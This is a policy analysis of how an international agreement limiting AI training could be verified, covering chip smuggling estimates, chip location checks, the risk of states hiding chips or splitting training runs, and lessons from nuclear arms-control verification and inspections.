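Ordinary mistakes could also exceed 1 percent. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its figures after finding that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The error had added around a million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of the total. An official registry should do better than a research group working from public data, but it would have to be very accurate before a 1 percent gap could be distinguished from an ordinary mistake.

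### How well tracking works today

The best evidence on how many chips get past export controls comes from smuggling into China, which the United States has barred from buying many advanced AI chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. It compares this figure with earlier estimates from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

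| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI combined two calculations, one based on known cases of chips leaving legal channels and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each one sells. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

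Two companies account for nearly nine-tenths of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of known cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of one, the server maker Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment through a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, slightly more than in the 1 percent example. The gap alone doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

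Prosecutors have brought more cases in 2026. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a technology company owner in California. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that the US government also tightened its rules in November by requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

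Public records show only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. That is about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Governments can demand records that researchers never see, but they need staff to examine them. CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget of the US export-control agency had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew.

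An AI agreement would probably work better than export controls in one respect, because China would also have to look for the chips. Selling them there is currently legal, so dealers can advertise openly. But no international body records where legally exported chips end up, either. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a US rule from January could allow the sale of up to a million H200-class chips to China.

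### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to messages. A server in a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a private key stored inside it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers would narrow the area further. An operator could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

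The private key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another computer that answers from the declared location while the real chip works elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. They expected better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop.

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that can show which country a chip is in. Such software could help owners trace stolen chips, but a government that wanted to hide its chips would not install it.

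### Tracking chips rather than data centers

Scher and Thiergart would still rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, repeated this advice in its *Summary* of March 2026.

Scher and Thiergart mainly argue that a state could hide its chips in small groups. It might divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each needing about 6 MW, the power used by about 5,500 American homes. These sites would not stand out, because roughly 500 data centers already had more than 10 MW according to a 2023 estimate. Inspecting every data center would also be wasteful, because most contain no AI chips, and politically difficult, because some run classified government networks. Chip factories are far fewer and easier to watch. Scher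 and Thiergart would still look for secret data centers, but they expect this to work reliably only for very large ones, such as those with more than 50,000 AI chips.

This argument is strongest for chips that factories have not yet made. Millions of chips are already in use, and nobody kept a central record of where they went. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explains that inspectors could not just wait for new chips to outnumber these, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's total.

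The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Owners would have to report their chips, and manufacturers and server companies would hand over sales records from the previous few years. Inspectors would visit suspicious sites, including aluminum smelters that might have become data centers. Governments would interview technicians, encourage whistleblowers, and watch repair shops and smuggling networks. Police could pose as chip buyers or sellers. To encourage smaller owners to participate, governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites. They could also buy broken chips to prevent repairs.

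The table shows the draft's deadlines and how useful its writers expect three of the methods to be to foreign verifiers.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity data | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
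| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |

The times assume about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per H100, 2.5 times the rate in the earlier example. The ratings are judgments, not test results. It is hard to understand why Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to foreign verifiers even for the smallest clusters, but only somewhat useful to the country's own authorities, who would have fuller records.

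The schedule is more realistic for large owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could start with these five companies and find most of the chips quickly. The other 29 percent is still about 6 million H100-equivalents, spread across many more owners.

Companies would probably resist sharing their sales records, which can reveal prices and how fast a customer is expanding. The draft suggests that foreign inspectors examine samples of sales instead of the full records. Sampling would help confirm that the recorded sales were genuine, but it could not uncover sales that a company had left out. To detect those, inspectors would need the total number of chips that left the factory.

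A government hiding chips could falsify its customs data. The Malaysian discrepancy came to light because Chinese customs had recorded the imports, and an agreement would give a cheating government a reason to stop recording them. Verifiers could still use the exporting country's figures for foreign chips. For chips made and installed in China, they would need access to Chinese factories and records from the foreign companies that supply those factories with memory and equipment.

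## Why a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test

An underground nuclear explosion sends shock waves through the rock, and stations in other countries can record them. A training run produces no comparable signal. Its heat and electricity use resemble those of any busy data center, and only a meter taking rapid readings at the site can detect the power cycle that distinguishes training from inference.

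### The dispute over three or seven inspections

Nuclear test monitoring began with a similar problem, because early seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The nuclear powers therefore argued about how many on-site inspections to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations, and both sides knew that inspectors might also spy. The negotiations for a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

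Seismology improved a great deal afterwards, and methods for recognizing AI training may improve too. But seismologists could make progress by adding stations in their own countries and studying the recordings, whereas the most informative signals from a training run don't leave the building. Better instruments therefore help only if the host state lets someone install them there.

Better instruments may not end the argument either. Daley points to the old debate about muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity. The technique was real, but how much it would help a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a comprehensive ban could pick the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters could stress how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. Negotiators of a compute threshold would argue in the same way about how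 large an undeclared run the system must detect, with what probability and how soon. Governments still disagree about very small nuclear tests after decades of work on the sensors, as the allegation about June 2020 showed.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

A compute threshold goes out of date because FLOP is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train an equally capable model. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. The test-ban treaty avoids this problem because it forbids every nuclear explosion.

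Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, which also depends on chips and prices, so it does not translate directly into training FLOP. But if the training FLOP needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, then two years after signing, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at signing.

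The parties could lower the threshold over time or let a technical body revise it. Nuclear safeguards already rely on a contested number. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, its estimate of the amount needed for one weapon. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), critics think a fraction of this, perhaps between a half and an eighth, could be enough. The safeguards have continued despite this disagreement, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

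Lowering the threshold would also make monitoring harder. On the newer chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 17 MW for 100 days, so the site could be too small to stand out in satellite images. An agreement that lowered its threshold as algorithms improved would gradually come to cover the runs that remote sensors are least able to detect.

### Splitting a run across sites

Developers already divide training among buildings, whereas a nuclear explosion can't be divided among test sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, where miles of fiber connect hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse Wonder models. A satellite analyst would still find all of these buildings in one place.

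Training slows down as the distance between chips grows, because they have to keep exchanging results. But Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and the 3,072 chips ran at over 96 percent of the speed they reached at a single site. Google also trained its Gemini model at multiple sites, according to the engineering notes *multicluster training*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that companies are developing networks to link data centers in different regions because single sites are running short of power and cooling. Traffic between distant sites will therefore often have an innocent explanation.

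Some groups have trained models over ordinary internet connections, but these runs are much smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 participants, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model and calls the run substantially larger than any earlier one on globally distributed computers.

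Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The Agora run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to train on 500 billion tokens. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on a trillion tokens, roughly 2,300 times less than 10²⁷.

Volunteers with home computers are a poor guide to what a state could do with its own fiber and thousands of identical chips. Still, it is unclear whether the 20 small sites in Scher and Thiergart's example could work together as efficiently as Nvidia's two sites.

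Splitting a run across sites makes the buildings harder to find, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed. The Agora run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized one. At that efficiency, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 230,000 H100-equivalents instead of 146,000, so chip accounting would show a larger gap. More sites also mean more technicians, suppliers and network links that could expose the project. An agreement would have to count linked sites as one run, and Daley notes that a run spread across companies or countries also raises the question of whom to hold responsible.

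### Data from the state under suspicion

Grid and customs data come from the government being inspected or from companies it can pressure. The International Monitoring System also has stations in the countries it monitors, but if a government tampered with its own station, stations abroad could still record the test. Inspectors would have no such foreign record to check a power company's meter readings against.

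Much of nuclear verification also starts with what a state reports about itself. Under IAEA safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and its location, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise ones of a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion from a declared facility. Plant operators must also announce certain deliveries and keep them in place for a set time so that inspectors can check them at short notice.

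A false declaration is risky when inspectors may discover it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight. An AI monitoring network that collected only official grid and customs figures would have no inspections to check those declarations.

### The time available to respond

A trained model is a set of files that its developer can copy and hide in many places. Daley argues that a monitoring system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has copied the model.

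AI monitors would, however, have an advantage over nuclear monitors. The IMS can detect a test only after the explosion, but a training run may last for months, so inspectors might catch it before it ends. The IAEA similarly tries to discover a diversion of nuclear material before the state can finish a weapon, so it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

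Inspectors of AI training would often have less time. A 100-day run might leave time for an alarm, a request for an explanation and a visit, but the same run would take only about 13 days using all of Colossus 2. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they may already have a useful copy if inspectors stop the run near the end. Daley therefore recommends checks on the chips during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run. The parties would also agree in advance on penalties, such as additional inspections or a loss of market access.

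### Dual use and the risk of espionage

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see other weaknesses in their comparison with arms control besides inspectors' pay and the pace of change in AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses experienced people because it caps employment at seven years. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, instead of just establishing whether a substance was present.

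The comparison with sarin exaggerates the contrast, because IAEA inspectors have spent decades checking nuclear material that power stations use legally. An agreement that limited only the FLOP used in training would also spare inspectors from judging how dangerous a model was, but its threshold would need regular revision.

Daley places AI between two older technologies, missile silos and fermenters, drawing on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognize. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. A large training cluster is conspicuous, but the same cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work.

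Checking such a cluster could reveal far more than whether its owner had broken a rule. A rival might use chip inventories, network traffic and usage records to learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power and how its leading laboratory organizes training. AI makes this worse, because a program that can find a hidden run in the data may also work out the laboratory's schedule. The rival could keep the data for years and analyze them again with better tools.

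Daley mainly argues that these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves the other side with more doubt. The other side, often under pressure from critics at home, then demands more access, which increases the fear of espionage. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring channel should reveal as little as possible beyond whether the state is complying, and that the inspected state should be able to audit what passed through it. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government.

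Arms control history offers some support for this worry. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the missile negotiations that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage. Yet under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under a later treaty, New START, the hosts put soft covers over the objects on top of a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

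AI inspectors would need an equivalent of those covers. It would have to be very reliable because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original, whereas a rival who glimpses a warhead's shape still doesn't have a warhead.

### What the nuclear record supports

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two activities that are both called "nuclear verification." IAEA safeguards operate inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear program stays civilian. Arms control verification operates between states that have agreed on limits, to check that each is keeping to them. It can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the IMS.

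Proposals for AI often mix arms control with nuclear-style safeguards. The worldwide sensor network comes from arms control, while counting chips resembles the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material. A US-Chinese agreement would be arms control, but if it relied on chip accounting, both countries would have to open much of their computing industry to inspectors. Baker describes a limited precedent, in which the nuclear powers volunteered their own commercial plants for safeguards to reassure states that feared a competitive disadvantage.

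Baker compared three types of nuclear agreement and looked at how well each system had detected violations up to 2023.

| Type of agreement | Main methods | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | Declarations, IAEA inspections and tips from intelligence agencies | No known major failure under the strongest rules, but weaker rules missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
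| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Satellites, and in some treaties also data exchanges and inspections | One accusation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties with extensive checks; the United States detected the missile in question |
| Nuclear test bans | Seismic and other remote sensors | IMS detection of all six North Korean tests; no clear violation of a ban |

This is a good record, but states have seldom seriously tested the strongest systems. Baker calls the IAEA's strongest rules, the Additional Protocols, nearly untested against secret weapons programs. The table would also omit any violation that nobody discovered.

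Baker expects the main objections to AI verification to concern secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each of these problems would become no harder than one that some nuclear agreement has already handled. A rough calculation suggests that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as the IAEA's verification work, or less, and the budget for that work was about $150 million in 2022.

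Baker considers two preparations most important. Researchers would need to develop affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without revealing secrets, and states would need to set up a limited system that they could strengthen quickly. The IAEA grew this way, starting with research reactors and later covering all declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. States then gave the agency more power to look for secret sites.

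Baker's argument is persuasive for each difficulty separately, but less so for all of them together. The examples come from different agreements, and handling one problem in a missile treaty and another under the IAEA does not show that a single AI agreement could handle both. AI security was also a lower political priority than nuclear weapons when Baker wrote, so states might have been less willing to accept cost and intrusion.

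More importantly for a global monitoring network, Baker's optimism depends on hardware inspections. The report considers training on large numbers of specialized chips with built-in verification mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would visit data centers to confirm that the chips were there and that nobody had altered them, neither of which remote sensors could confirm.

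The IAEA's experience also suggests that undeclared sites would remain a problem. According to Baker, the agency has no comprehensive method of its own for finding them and depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. Its biggest failures came from missing secret facilities, and an AI network would need remote sensors most for finding such facilities.

### Checks inside data centers

Later research has concentrated on what inspectors could do once they had access. Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 working paper, propose six layers of verification, each of which could provide largely independent evidence:

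- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- power meters and similar sensors, combined with repeating some of the declared work on trusted computers;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with employees;
- national intelligence.

The last three layers could start with little preparation, but they depend on employees who know about a violation and either report it or fail to conceal it. An operator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several problems, such as how to establish from network data that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared.

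*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* shows how some of these parts could fit together. Network taps would capture evidence of the computing, and the operator could not later change the record without being detected. Inspectors would then check a random sample on computers with no outside connection. These checks could show whether the chips had been training a model or running one, while limiting what the inspectors learned.

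Engineers have begun to build such equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both projects are much smaller than a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips.

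The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in new equipment.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They see room for cooperation on risks that cross borders, but some of the methods are more mature than others. They write that finding practical arrangements both countries would accept will require more research and testing, as well as work with governments and companies.

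An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's verification system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and recommends short rounds of testing. These could begin unofficially or as parallel national exercises before the two governments have agreed on any limits.
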